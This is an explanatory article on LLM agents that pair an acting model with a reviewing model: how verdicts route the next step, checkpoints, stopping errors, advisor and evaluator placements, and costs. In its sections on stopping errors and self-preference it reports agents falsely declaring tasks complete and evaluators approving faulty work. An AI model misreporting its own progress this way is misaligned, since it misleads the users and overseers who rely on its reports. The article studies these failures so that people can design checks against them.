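# Separate acting and reviewing models in LLM agents: how they route, roll back and stop

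## Agent loops, reviewers and state graphs

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, run a command, edit a file or move money. The model only produces text, so it writes a request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. Code then executes the request and returns the result to the model as text. Many agents also use a second model, or a second call to the same model with different instructions, to review the results and judge whether the work should continue, return to an earlier point or end.

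### The basic loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request with instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt grows with each pass because every query contains the whole history so far. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

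Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a developer guide to the same cycle in the company's agent software, follows a request to fix the failing tests in a file. On the first turn, the model runs the test suite and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth turn is a text message reporting the fix, and the run ends because the message contains no tool call. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent. A cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit.

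In both systems, the code decides whether to end the loop by checking whether the model's output contains a tool call. It does not check the tests. The closing message in Anthropic's example was true because the model had just rerun the tests, but the loop would also have ended if the model had written the same message after only reading the files.

### Who acts, who reviews, who decides what runs

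In an invented example, a passenger has a €420 ticket for a Tuesday flight and asks to move to Thursday, when the fare is €340. The airline charges no change fee. Its agent has four tools: look up a booking, search for flights, change a booking and issue a refund. The task is complete when the airline's database shows the passenger on the Thursday flight and the payment service shows a single refund of €80 to the original card. Both records are part of the environment state, which is what databases, files and outside services actually contain, regardless of what the agent writes in its transcript.

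The acting model chooses and issues the tool calls. The reviewing model reads the results and gives a verdict. It may be a stronger model, a weaker one or the same one under a different prompt. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) prints a typical reviewing prompt, written for question answering. It instructs the model not to assume that an answer is right or wrong, to flag an error only where it can identify a specific mistake, and to leave writing a new answer to a later step. The controller is the program code that calls both models, reads the verdict and runs whatever comes next.

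Five verdicts cover what a controller can usefully do with a review:

| Verdict | What the controller does | In the booking case |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Calls the acting model for the next step | The search found a Thursday seat at €340, so the change comes next |
| Retry | Calls the acting model for the same step again, usually with the reviewer's objection attached | The airline's system rejected the change because the agent sent the date in the wrong format |
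| Roll back | Returns the run to an earlier saved point and discards the steps after it | The agent picked a flight from the wrong airport and planned several steps around it |
| Stop with success | Ends the run and reports the task as complete | The database shows the Thursday flight and the payment service shows the €80 |
| Give up | Ends the run and reports failure, or hands the case to a person | Thursday has sold out and the passenger accepts no other day |

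The reviewing model's verdict is text, so it has no effect until the controller acts on it. If the model outputs "roll back" but the developer hasn't written code to handle that output, no rollback happens.

### The loop as a state graph

One common way to write such a controller is as a state graph, a set of steps (nodes) joined by transitions (edges), all of which read and update one shared record. LangGraph, an open-source framework from LangChain, has made the form familiar. In LangChain's *Graph API*, the framework's reference guide, nodes and edges are ordinary functions. A node does a piece of work, which may include calling a model. A normal edge always leads to the same next node. A conditional edge calls a routing function, which reads the record and returns either the name of the node to run next or a special marker, END, that ends the path.

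With an acting and a reviewing model, the smallest useful graph looks like this:

```
record = {task, messages, verdict}

act(record):     call the acting model; run any tool call; append both to messages
review(record):  call the reviewing model on task and messages; overwrite verdict

route(record):
    if verdict is "stop with success" or "give up": return END
    return act

edge:             START -> act
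edge:             act -> review
conditional edge: review -> route(record)
```

The acting model in this graph can no longer end the run by itself. If it writes "Your booking has been changed" and calls no tool, the review node still runs, and the routing function uses only the verdict to choose the next node. The verdicts "continue" and "retry" both lead back to the act node. They differ in what the record contains, so a working version would also store the reviewer's objection where the acting model will read it. A rollback needs another node that restores an earlier state before the acting model runs again.

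The shared record holds what later steps need, which includes the task, the messages and tool results so far, the latest verdict and perhaps a count of attempts. Each field has its own rule for merging updates. By default, LangGraph replaces a field's old value with the new one, which suits the verdict. A developer can make a field append updates instead, for example to keep earlier messages in the message list.

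Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, show that a routing function can be simple. One of their examples turns a business question into a database query, checks the query and runs it. After the check, the routing function reads two fields. It returns "execute" if the error field is empty, "retry" if there is an error and attempts remain, and "fail" otherwise. No model is involved in that choice, so a developer can test it without calling one. They advise against using a graph for a short, linear task with no branches and no state to preserve, because a plain loop does the same job with fewer parts.

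A checkpoint is a saved copy of the record. LangGraph saves one after every "super-step", a single tick of the graph in which all scheduled nodes run. For a graph with two nodes in sequence, LangChain counts four checkpoints: an empty one at the start, one with the user's input, and one after each node. Each checkpoint also stores which node comes next, so a run can resume after a crash or a pause. A developer can also go back to an older checkpoint. LangGraph then skips the nodes before it and reruns the later ones, including their model calls and requests to outside services. In the booking run, a checkpoint contains the airline system's message confirming the change but not the airline's database, so going back to an earlier checkpoint does not undo the change there.

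### Where the pattern came from

The single-model loop goes back to *ReAct*, in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B model to alternate between written thoughts, actions and the resulting observations. For question answering, the model could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer, so the same model controlled both the research and when it ended. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. A recurring fault was that the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

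*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among three components. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model turns a poor score into written advice, which the actor reads on its next trial. Trials repeat until the evaluator accepts the result. In the terms used above, the evaluator has two verdicts, "stop with success" and "roll back to the very beginning". The evaluator can be a hand-written rule instead of a language model. On ALFWorld, such a rule triggered a reflection whenever the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. With that rule, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials. It could also reset the game after each failure, which an agent cannot do with an airline's booking system. The design is still in use in *Increasing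 Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), which pairs a ReAct-style actor with an evaluator that scores it after each action.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is a simpler scheme without separate components. One model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, for up to four rounds or until its own feedback signals that it can stop. On open-ended writing, the results scored well with human and automatic judges. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its score on grade-school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the small gain in mathematics to the criticism step. ChatGPT's feedback there was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and gains grew to more than five points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong.

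*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined where the reported gains in reasoning had come from. Several earlier experiments, including Reflexion's, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains this way, and GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The answer key served as the reviewer, mainly by preventing revisions to answers that were already correct. When the model had to decide without the key whether to keep its answer, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 41.8%. When GPT-3.5 changed a mathematics answer, it turned a right one into a wrong one more often than the reverse.

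They also tested whether models that criticise each other do better because of the criticism or because of the extra attempts. With nine responses per problem, a debate among copies of one model reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Because a second model always requires extra calls, any claim that it helps has to be checked against a majority vote with the same number of responses.

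These numbers come from 2023 models, and today's models reason far better. Even so, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a growing literature, including work on newer systems, that still finds self-correction limited without outside feedback. It cites a 2026 result by Li that weaker models repair a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do, because the errors that strong models still make are deeper. This is less discouraging for agents, because a reviewer in an agent loop often has tool results to read, and a reply from the airline's database is outside feedback of the kind that Huang and colleagues had removed. How much a reviewer helps should then depend heavily on whether it reads such replies or only the acting model's account of them.

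Developers were building these loops as graphs by early 2024. Gola (2024), in *Reflection Agents*, published a LangGraph version with a "generate" node, a "reflect" node and a conditional edge between them. The routing function ended the run once there were more than six messages, regardless of what the reflector had written. Gola warned that reflection not grounded in an external process might not improve the result much.

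### Stopping too early and stopping too late

A loop that relies on a judgement to stop can stop too early or too late. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes both errors in its taxonomy of agent failures. Premature termination is stopping before the task is fully complete, and a termination miss is continuing after it is done. The taxonomy lists unjustified repetition of earlier steps separately, since an agent can repeat steps without having finished the task.

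In the booking case, an agent terminates prematurely if it moves the passenger to Thursday, writes a confirmation and never issues the refund. If it also declares the task done, that is a false completion. An agent carries on too long if it issues the €80, does not register that it has finished, and issues another €80. The harm from an extra step depends on the tool. Checking the booking again costs a fraction of a cent, while a second refund costs the airline €80.

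Both errors occur in recent agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a test on research tasks, records a run in which the model qwen3.7-max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis and announced that it was ready for the next instruction, but it had run no experiment and scored zero. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software for blind users, describes an agent that created the new Excel sheet the user wanted but failed to signal that it had finished, then kept pressing the button and adding more sheets. Across all the models in that study, failures to recognise when to stop, whether by stopping too early, continuing too long or repeating actions pointlessly, accounted for 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts (19.1%). The share for GPT-5 alone was 17.6%.

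*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tracks agents in simulated physical environments and records separately when the environment reaches the goal state and when the agent ends its run. Agents that correctly reported success did so, on average, within one or two steps of reaching the goal, so slow reporting does not seem to be the main problem. The more serious failures occur when agents never recognize that they have reached the goal, or report success without having reached it.

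A reviewer that always answers "continue" never stops too early but carries on too long, and always answering "stop with success" has the opposite problem. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests for both errors by starting every task from two checkpoints, one where the evidence already supports stopping and one where something is missing that the agent could still fix. A reviewer has to get both right to score well, so it can't rely on giving the same answer every time.

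## Where the reviewing model sits and what it adds

A controller can call a reviewing model at almost any point in a run. The choice of point determines how often a review happens, what evidence the reviewer reads and whether its verdict has any force. Anthropic has described three placements in detail:

| Placement | What starts a review | What the reviewer reads | Tools | Force of the verdict |
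|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor on request | The acting model calls it | The whole transcript | None | Advice only |
| Evaluator after a unit of work | The acting model hands over a finished piece | Agreed criteria, files and the running application | A web browser | A failing grade sends the work back |
| Goal checker | The controller calls it after every turn | The user's condition and the transcript | None | Ends the loop or starts another turn |

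Controllers can also start reviews on a fixed schedule, such as every ten steps. Anthropic made most of the measurements below on its own products. Its Claude models range from Haiku, the smallest and cheapest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable.

### A stronger model, consulted on request

In April 2026 Anthropic released the advisor tool, which lets a small, cheap acting model consult a larger, more capable one partway through a task. The smaller model runs the whole task and calls the larger one when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably settle. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) contrasts this with the more familiar arrangement, in which a large model divides the work among smaller ones.

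The consultation works like any other tool call. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the developer documentation, gives the sequence:

1. The acting model emits a call named "advisor" with no arguments.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the full transcript, including the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, every tool result and the text the acting model has written so far in that turn.
3. The advisor, which has its own instructions and no tools, writes its advice. The server discards the reasoning behind it.
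4. The advice comes back as a tool result, and the acting model continues.

The call takes no arguments, so the acting model controls only when the review happens. It can't withhold an unfavorable tool result from the advisor.

The advice may be a plan, a correction or a stop signal. A stop signal goes back to the acting model, which may end the run or go on calling tools. With the newest Opus model as advisor, a developer can't add a conditional edge that reads the advice and ends the run in code, because the developer's program receives the advice only in encrypted form. Opus 4.8 still returns plain text. Anthropic describes the acting model in Claude Code, its coding agent, as generally following the advice but departing from it when a recommended step fails or a file contradicts it. Giving the acting model this authority is reasonable when the advisor can't open the file. In the booking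 case, an advisor could detect that the transcript contains no refund call, but it could not query the payment service.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software problems in nine programming languages, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6 alone and cost 11.9% less per task. The advisor's effect is hard to isolate, because Sonnet alone ran with thinking on, while Sonnet with the advisor ran with thinking off and an extra prompt about when to consult. On BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 hard web-research questions, Haiku 4.5 rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with an Opus advisor. This result is easier to interpret, because thinking was off in every run and Haiku did not get the extra prompt. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but it cost 85% less per task.

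Haiku gained far more than Sonnet, though on a different test. According to Anthropic's documentation, the benefit shrinks as the acting model's ability approaches the advisor's. Anthropic's experiments with reminders fit this pattern. If the acting model had not consulted the advisor by its second turn, it received a short message suggesting that it do so. This raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about seven points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. Some of that difference probably reflects how often each model consults the advisor without a reminder, since Opus already tends to do so at a suitable rate.

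Newer pairings reach higher scores but don't always save money. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 advisor scored within 10% of Fable 5 alone on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, at 63% of the price. In the podcast episode *Fable 5 as Advisor*, Krohn relays the company's figures for 482 tasks. Sonnet 5 alone passed just over 75% at $0.75 a task, the pair passed 84% at $1.40, and Fable 5 alone passed 92% at more than $2. Sonnet consulted Fable only about once per task, yet the pair cost nearly twice as much as Sonnet alone. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $1.00 per solved task for Sonnet alone and $1.67 for the pair.

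### The acting model has to know when to ask

An advisor helps only on cases where the acting model consults it. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) tested this with an insurance agent that investigates a car claim and then approves it, denies it, sends it to a supervisor or refers it to the fraud unit. Each configuration handled the same ten claims twice. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model thinks and how many tools it uses.

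| Configuration | Correct out of 10, two trials | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 7 and 4 | $0.02 |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 advisor | 9 and 7 | $0.13 and $0.10 |
| Sonnet 5 alone, low effort | 9 and 8 | $0.05 |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 advisor | 8 and 8 | $0.08 and $0.05 |
| Sonnet 5 alone, medium effort | 10 and 10 | $0.05 |
| Opus 5 alone, low effort | 10 and 10 | $0.12 |

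The advisor corrected some of Haiku's errors but gave Sonnet no net improvement. When the acting models consulted it, the claims came back correct. The errors were borderline cases that an acting model had settled without consulting, and recognising such a case takes the judgement that the weaker model lacks. Ten claims are too few to rank close configurations, and Lehrburger recommends around fifty cases and at least five trials before a production decision. Still, the result for Sonnet at medium effort is hard to dismiss, because it got every claim right at about half the price of Haiku with an advisor.

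Lehrburger's remedy is to trigger the consultation with a signal that ordinary code can test, such as a payout above a threshold or a fraud score in a certain band. The controller can then force an advisor call on that request, at least with older acting models. Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject forced tool calls, so Anthropic recommends a reminder in the prompt for them instead.

Reminders can make a model consult the advisor too early. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 called the advisor immediately in 98% of runs with a reminder, and Sonnet did so in 74%, whether or not they had gathered anything worth reviewing. On workloads where the first consultation normally came at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn coincided with a drop of three to four points. Coding and research also call for different instructions on when to consult. A prompt that required Haiku to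 consult before its first edit raised its pass rate by about 7.5 points on a coding test but lowered its score by about four points on a web-research test.

For longer tasks, Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the acting model to consult the advisor once before committing to an approach and again before declaring the task done. The acting model should save its work before the second consultation, in case the session ends while the advisor is running. The second consultation is the closest the tool comes to a review of whether to stop, and the acting model can skip it.

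In principle, the advisor need not be the larger model, although Anthropic's API rejects any advisor weaker than the acting model. Chawla's *Advisor Strategy in Agents* describes "Advisor Models", a February 2026 paper from UC Berkeley. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to write advice on each task for another model, which they kept fixed and whose internals they could not access. A small trained advisor could plausibly help if it has learned something specific to the task that the acting model was never taught, which is a different benefit from greater general ability.

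### An evaluator after each unit of work

In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of a system that builds complete web applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. A planner expands the prompt into a product specification. A generator, the acting model, writes the application in "sprints" of one feature each. An evaluator reviews each sprint and decides whether it passes.

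Before the generator wrote any code for a sprint, it proposed what it would build and how to verify success. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract that defined "done". For the level editor of a game-making program, the contract had 27 criteria.

The evaluator then used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It tested the interface, the requests to the server and the contents of the database. It graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, each with a minimum score. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults to fix. This verdict was binding, unlike the advisor's stop signal.

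The engineer compared the full system with a single agent on the game-making program, using Opus 4.5 throughout. The full system cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked plausible at first, but its games did not work. Characters appeared on screen and did not respond to any input because the code connecting them to the game was broken, and nothing in the interface showed this. In the full system's version, the engineer could move a character and play, although one level had a wall too high to jump.

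The comparison used one pair of runs, and the engineer who built the system judged the results. The planner also contributed by turning the one-sentence prompt into a specification of 16 features, while the single agent had only the sentence. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the whole system than for the evaluator alone.

The sprints became unnecessary with Opus 4.6, a stronger model, so the engineer removed them and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. The evaluator was overhead on work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still caught real faults on harder parts. A later run built a browser-based music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator reported after the first build that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and after the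 second that the record button switched on and off without capturing microphone sound.

### A small model after every turn

Claude Code's `/goal` command adds a review where the basic agent loop would end. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass", and the acting model starts work. In Anthropic's documentation for the command, a "turn" is everything the acting model does before it would hand control back to the user, which may include many tool calls. At the end of each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model (Haiku by default).

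The checker returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the acting model receives the reason as guidance. "Met" ends the loop and records success, while "Impossible" ends it and records failure. These correspond to the earlier terms continue, stop with success and give up, and there is no verdict for rolling back. All three verdicts are binding because the controller acts on them without consulting the acting model.

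This reverses the advisor's arrangement, since the stronger model does the work and the cheaper one can end the run. It makes sense only if checking the condition is much easier than meeting it, as when a test command has just printed its result. The checker has no tools and can't read files, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions it can verify from the acting model's output.

For the booking agent, "the passenger is on the Thursday flight" is a poor condition because the checker might accept a confident claim from the acting model as proof. A better condition requires a booking lookup made after the change and a payment lookup showing a single €80 refund. Like every judge of this kind, the checker would still read a transcript rather than the databases, but the transcript should now contain replies from both services.

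Some decisions do not involve the checker. If the acting model goes several turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user. If a background command is still running at the end of a turn, Claude Code postpones the check to a later turn. A developer can also replace the checker with a script through a "Stop hook", code that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. For a condition such as passing tests, a script that runs the tests and reads the exit code uses less compute and is more dependable.

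Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends adding a cap such as "stop after 5 tries" to the goal. In the `/goal` command, the cap is part of the condition's text. The acting model reports its progress against the cap, and the checker judges from the conversation whether the run has reached it. The cap depends on both models reading and counting correctly, so it isn't a hard limit.

### Which part of the separation matters

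Adding a reviewer can change the context, the prompt, the model and the tools all at once. The three placements combine these changes differently, so we can learn something about each change by comparing them, but no experiment here varies one while holding the other three fixed.

A separate reviewing model may still read the same context as the acting model. Anthropic's documentation for `/goal` says that a fresh model decides whether the work is complete. That model did not do the work, but it reads the same conversation, including the acting model's explanation of why it has finished. The advisor also reads the whole conversation. The application-building evaluator was more independent because it worked from files, a contract and the running program.

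Separating the two roles did not by itself make the evaluator strict. In early runs, Anthropic's engineer saw it find legitimate faults, dismiss them as minor and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults that appeared only in unusual cases.

Changing the evaluator's prompt did help. The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that differed from his or her own, and revised the instructions. It took several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable. The engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. This is a practical argument for separating the two, because a developer can make the reviewing model more suspicious without making the acting model hesitant at every step.

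Some of the benefit may come from the written criteria rather than the reviewer. In an earlier experiment on web design, the engineer gave the same criteria to the generator and the evaluator. Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the designs were better than those from an unprompted model. A fair test of a reviewer should therefore give the acting model the same criteria when it works alone.

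A second check is useful only if it can find something the first could not, and asking the acting model to check itself does not guarantee this. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes a customer-support test in which Opus 5 took an instruction to "verify twice" literally. It repeated the order lookup on every refund, using extra tokens to fetch the same record.

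Using a different model as the reviewer might help because it is more capable or because it does not share the acting model's bias towards its own work. Haiku's large gain on BrowseComp supports the first explanation. The second depends on self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own output above equally good work from elsewhere. Anthropic's engineer observed that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, most of all in design, where no test can check their judgment. ChatGPT's uncritical feedback in the Self-Refine experiments also suggests self-preference.

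Neither observation establishes self-preference in the strict sense. A model might approve its own bad work because it favours its own work, because it can't detect the fault, or because it is lenient with all work. Telling these apart would require having the same reviewer grade unlabelled work of equal quality from itself and from other sources. The engineer describes the evaluator as inclined to be lenient towards text from any language model, which is closer to the third explanation. If that is right, using a reviewer from another vendor would not fix the problem. Developers can easily try such pairings. Krohn notes that OpenRouter, which offers models from many vendors, launched an advisor tool in June that lets any model advise any other, although OpenRouter argues for the tool mainly on price.

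The reviewer doesn't need to be a different model. The evaluator that found the silent record button was a Claude model reviewing a Claude model's work, and it used a browser. The button looked right, so a reviewer that saw only a description or a screenshot of the page would have had little reason to object. As in the earlier self-correction experiments, the review worked because of outside feedback. The evaluator's tools also limited what it could check. Claude can't hear, so it could confirm that the music program had a mixer but not that the music was good.

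For most agents, access to evidence seems to be the first thing to give a reviewer, followed by a sceptical prompt with explicit criteria. A more capable reviewer matters most when the acting model is weak. Using a different vendor's model to reduce self-preference is the least supported of these options.

### What a second model costs

The price of a review depends less on the length of the verdict than on the amount the reviewer has to read. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, and $0.10 and $0.50 for Haiku 5.5. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

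Suppose Sonnet 5.5 completes a task in 20 calls. Its first prompt contains 10,000 tokens, and each call adds 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return the rest. Since every call rereads the whole history, Sonnet reads 580,000 tokens in total and writes 10,000. Without caching, that costs $1.16 for input and $0.10 for output, or $1.26 in total.

| Added reviewer | Tokens it reads | Tokens it writes | Its cost |
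|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 advisor, after calls 3 and 20 | 66,000 | 3,200 | $0.33 |
| Haiku 5.5 checker, after every call | 620,000 | 2,000 | $0.06 |
| Opus 5.5 checker, after every call | 620,000 | 2,000 | $2.52 |

Sonnet must also reread the transcript to resume after each consultation, which adds $0.13 and brings the total to $1.72. If the early advice shortens the run from 20 calls to 15, the total falls to about $1.20, slightly below the price of the original run without an advisor. Saving only four calls would not bring it below that price. Adding a more expensive model can therefore reduce the total cost, as Anthropic reported in April. A small checker is cheap even when it runs at every call, but a strong one run that often costs twice as much as the work it reviews.

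Caching changes these costs considerably, because a provider can store the processed form of a prompt and charge much less when the next call begins with the same text. Martin points out that each cache belongs to one model, so a reviewer can't use the acting model's. Lehrburger's August cost code sets cached reads at a tenth of the input price. At that ratio, the 20 Sonnet calls cost about $0.33 instead of $1.26. The two consultations still cost $0.33 for Opus alone, which doubles the bill, and saving five cheap calls no longer covers their cost. In Claude Code, Anthropic does not cache the advisor's input. On the API, a developer can turn on caching for the advisor, which saves money from about three consultations in a conversation.

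Advice can also run long on difficult problems. On a hard reasoning test, Anthropic measured averages of 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per consultation. A cap of 2,048 tokens reduced these averages about sevenfold, with almost no truncated answers and no detectable loss of quality, although each configuration ran on only 40 problems. The server passes the remaining token allowance to the advisor, so the advisor can shorten its answer to fit.

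Anthropic recommends that developers considering an advisor first run the acting model alone, the pair, and the stronger model alone on their own tasks. Lehrburger's claims show why the third run is useful, since Opus 5 at low effort got everything right for about the same money as Haiku with Opus on call. The 2023 debate experiments suggest adding a fourth run, in which the acting model works alone and the reviewer's budget goes to extra independent attempts.

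## How a verdict becomes the next step

Suppose the booking agent has moved the passenger to Thursday but has not issued the €80 refund. The reviewing model writes two sentences about the missing refund and ends with the line "verdict: continue". Before the acting model can run again, ordinary code has to find that line, store its value and use it to choose a node:

```
review(record):
    text = call the reviewing model
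    record.verdict = parse(text)

routes = { "continue": act, "retry": act, "roll back": restore,
           "stop with success": END, "give up": END }

route(record):
    return routes[record.verdict]
```

The parser reduces the text to one of five known values. The review node writes that value into the shared record, and the routing function looks up the node that goes with it. This can go wrong in several places:

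| Fault | In the booking case | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | The reviewer describes the missing refund and never writes a verdict line | Whatever the developer chose as the default, or crashes |
| Malformed verdict | The reviewer puts "continue" inside a JSON object, and the parser expects a plain last line | Discards a correct judgement |
| Wrong value | The reviewer writes "stop with success" | Ends the run without the refund |
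| Stale field | The review call times out, and the record still contains the previous verdict | Acts on a judgement of earlier results |
| Unmapped route | The reviewer writes "escalate", which is not among the five values | Crashes or falls back on a default |

Code can catch most of these faults by checking the verdict's form and when the review took place. These checks can't detect a wrong value, because "stop with success" looks the same whether or not the refund exists.

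### Stale fields and unmapped routes

According to LangChain, a field in LangGraph's record keeps its last value by default until a node replaces it, so a verdict can become stale. If the review node catches a timeout and returns no verdict, the old one stays. Suppose the passenger asks for another change in the same conversation. The record may still contain "stop with success" from the first request, and a failed review would then end the second request before the agent had done the work. To prevent this, a developer can clear the verdict before each review or store each verdict with the number of the step it refers to.

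Developers often want to keep old values. Honegumi RAG Assistant's *Source code for honegumi_rag_assistant.nodes.reviewer* shows a LangGraph reviewer for an assistant that writes optimisation scripts in Python. When the reviewer asks for a revision, its code leaves the retrieved reference documents out of the update so that LangGraph will preserve them. A verdict should not be carried over in this way, because it applies only to the results the reviewer has just read.

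According to its reference page, LangChain's *add_conditional_edges* lets a developer supply a mapping from the routing function's return values to nodes. If the function returns a value that isn't in the mapping, the run may crash. In *KeyError*, a post on LangChain's forum, a user supplied an empty mapping and a routing function that returned END. The run crashed because the mapping had no entry for END, which at least alerted the developer to the problem.

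A default can hide the same fault. Course notes from KodeKloud include a routing function that returns "answer" when the field it needs is missing, so a missing decision is treated as a decision to answer. If a booking agent's default were "stop with success", every lost verdict would be reported as a completed booking. LangGraph can also stop without an error. According to a forum reply to Jun in *Debug issues during node transitions*, the internal loop ends with the status "done" when a step schedules no further node. This status means only that no node is waiting to run, so the passenger may still not have the refund.

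### The signals that frameworks use

Many frameworks have no separate reviewer by default and take their stop signal from the acting model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined what signal determines whether the loop continues in 17 widely used frameworks. In 13 of them, a model generates that signal.

| Signal | Frameworks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No tool call in the reply | 6 | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, Vercel AI SDK |
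| A dedicated finish tool | 3 | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT's classic loop |
| A text marker | 2 | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A model signal of undocumented type | 2 | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| A runtime rule | 3 | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
| Incomplete documentation | 1 | CrewAI |

LangGraph is one of the six frameworks in the first row because its ready-made ReAct agent stops when a reply contains no tool call, although developers can write their own conditional edges. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for breadth, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate of the share of deployed agents that work this way.

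A runtime rule is a decision that framework code computes from structured data, such as an event, a condition or a count of rounds. The data may still come from a model. In the review graph above, for example, the rule is a conditional edge that reads a field the reviewing model filled in. The rule would be independent of the models only if code filled that field from the airline's database and the payment service.

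The most common signal, a reply without a tool call, is also ambiguous, because an agent may write one when it has finished, has a question or has lost track of the task. Wang and colleagues also read the source code of five deployed programs, and all five use the presence or absence of tool calls as a signal. In OpenHands, a coding agent, a text reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the current task. OpenHands has a separate "stuck" status but uses it elsewhere. A booking agent built this way could ask "Shall I issue the refund now?" and be logged as finished.

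Pipecat, a framework for voice agents, calls the model again only if the tool's result counts as true in Python, where an empty list counts as false. A flight search that returned an empty list could therefore leave the agent silent when it should be telling the passenger that there are no seats.

A finish tool makes the model's intent clear, but the model can still call it too early. Wang and colleagues give an example from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle telecom and retail service tasks. The task required a connection of at least 200 Mbps, but the agent called the finish tool after measuring 27.5 Mbps. The example comes from a mode with no simulated customer, where the model's own signal ends the run. In this mode, gpt-4.1 ended 63 of the 114 telecom tasks with a score of zero, and gpt-5.5 ended 30. A zero score doesn't prove that the model falsely believed it had finished.

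### Accuracy depends on the stage of the task

Wang and colleagues then measured how accurately models report progress. They instructed agents in τ²-bench to end every message to the simulated customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. For each message, a program replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and derived the correct tag before reading the model's. If the agent hadn't changed anything yet, the program accepted either of the first two tags, because the environment state is the same for both.

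Acting models produced the tags when reporting on their own work. A reviewing model's verdict passes through the same kind of parser and field, so the results about formatting and routing also apply to verdicts, but the error rates may not.

Of the 11 models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, seven supplied the tag at least 93.2% of the time. The other four supplied it at most 10.1% of the time, so a controller waiting for their tags would usually have had nothing to read. Among the models that did report, four successive OpenAI models show how the errors moved:

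| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| gpt-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| gpt-6-astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The older models did poorly at tagging the middle of a task. Across the five models that were weakest there, 82 to 90% of the well-formed but wrong tags indicated a stage before the agent had acted, and the rest marked the task complete too early. A controller that relied on a tag for the earlier stage might have the agent repeat a change it had already made.

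The newest models have nearly the opposite problem. Gpt-6-astra was always right mid-task, but after completion it still reported remaining work more than half the time. Claude-opus-5 and gemini-3.8-flash were also more accurate mid-task than at the end, when each was right about 64% of the time. A controller that stopped only on the completed tag would often keep these models running after they had finished.

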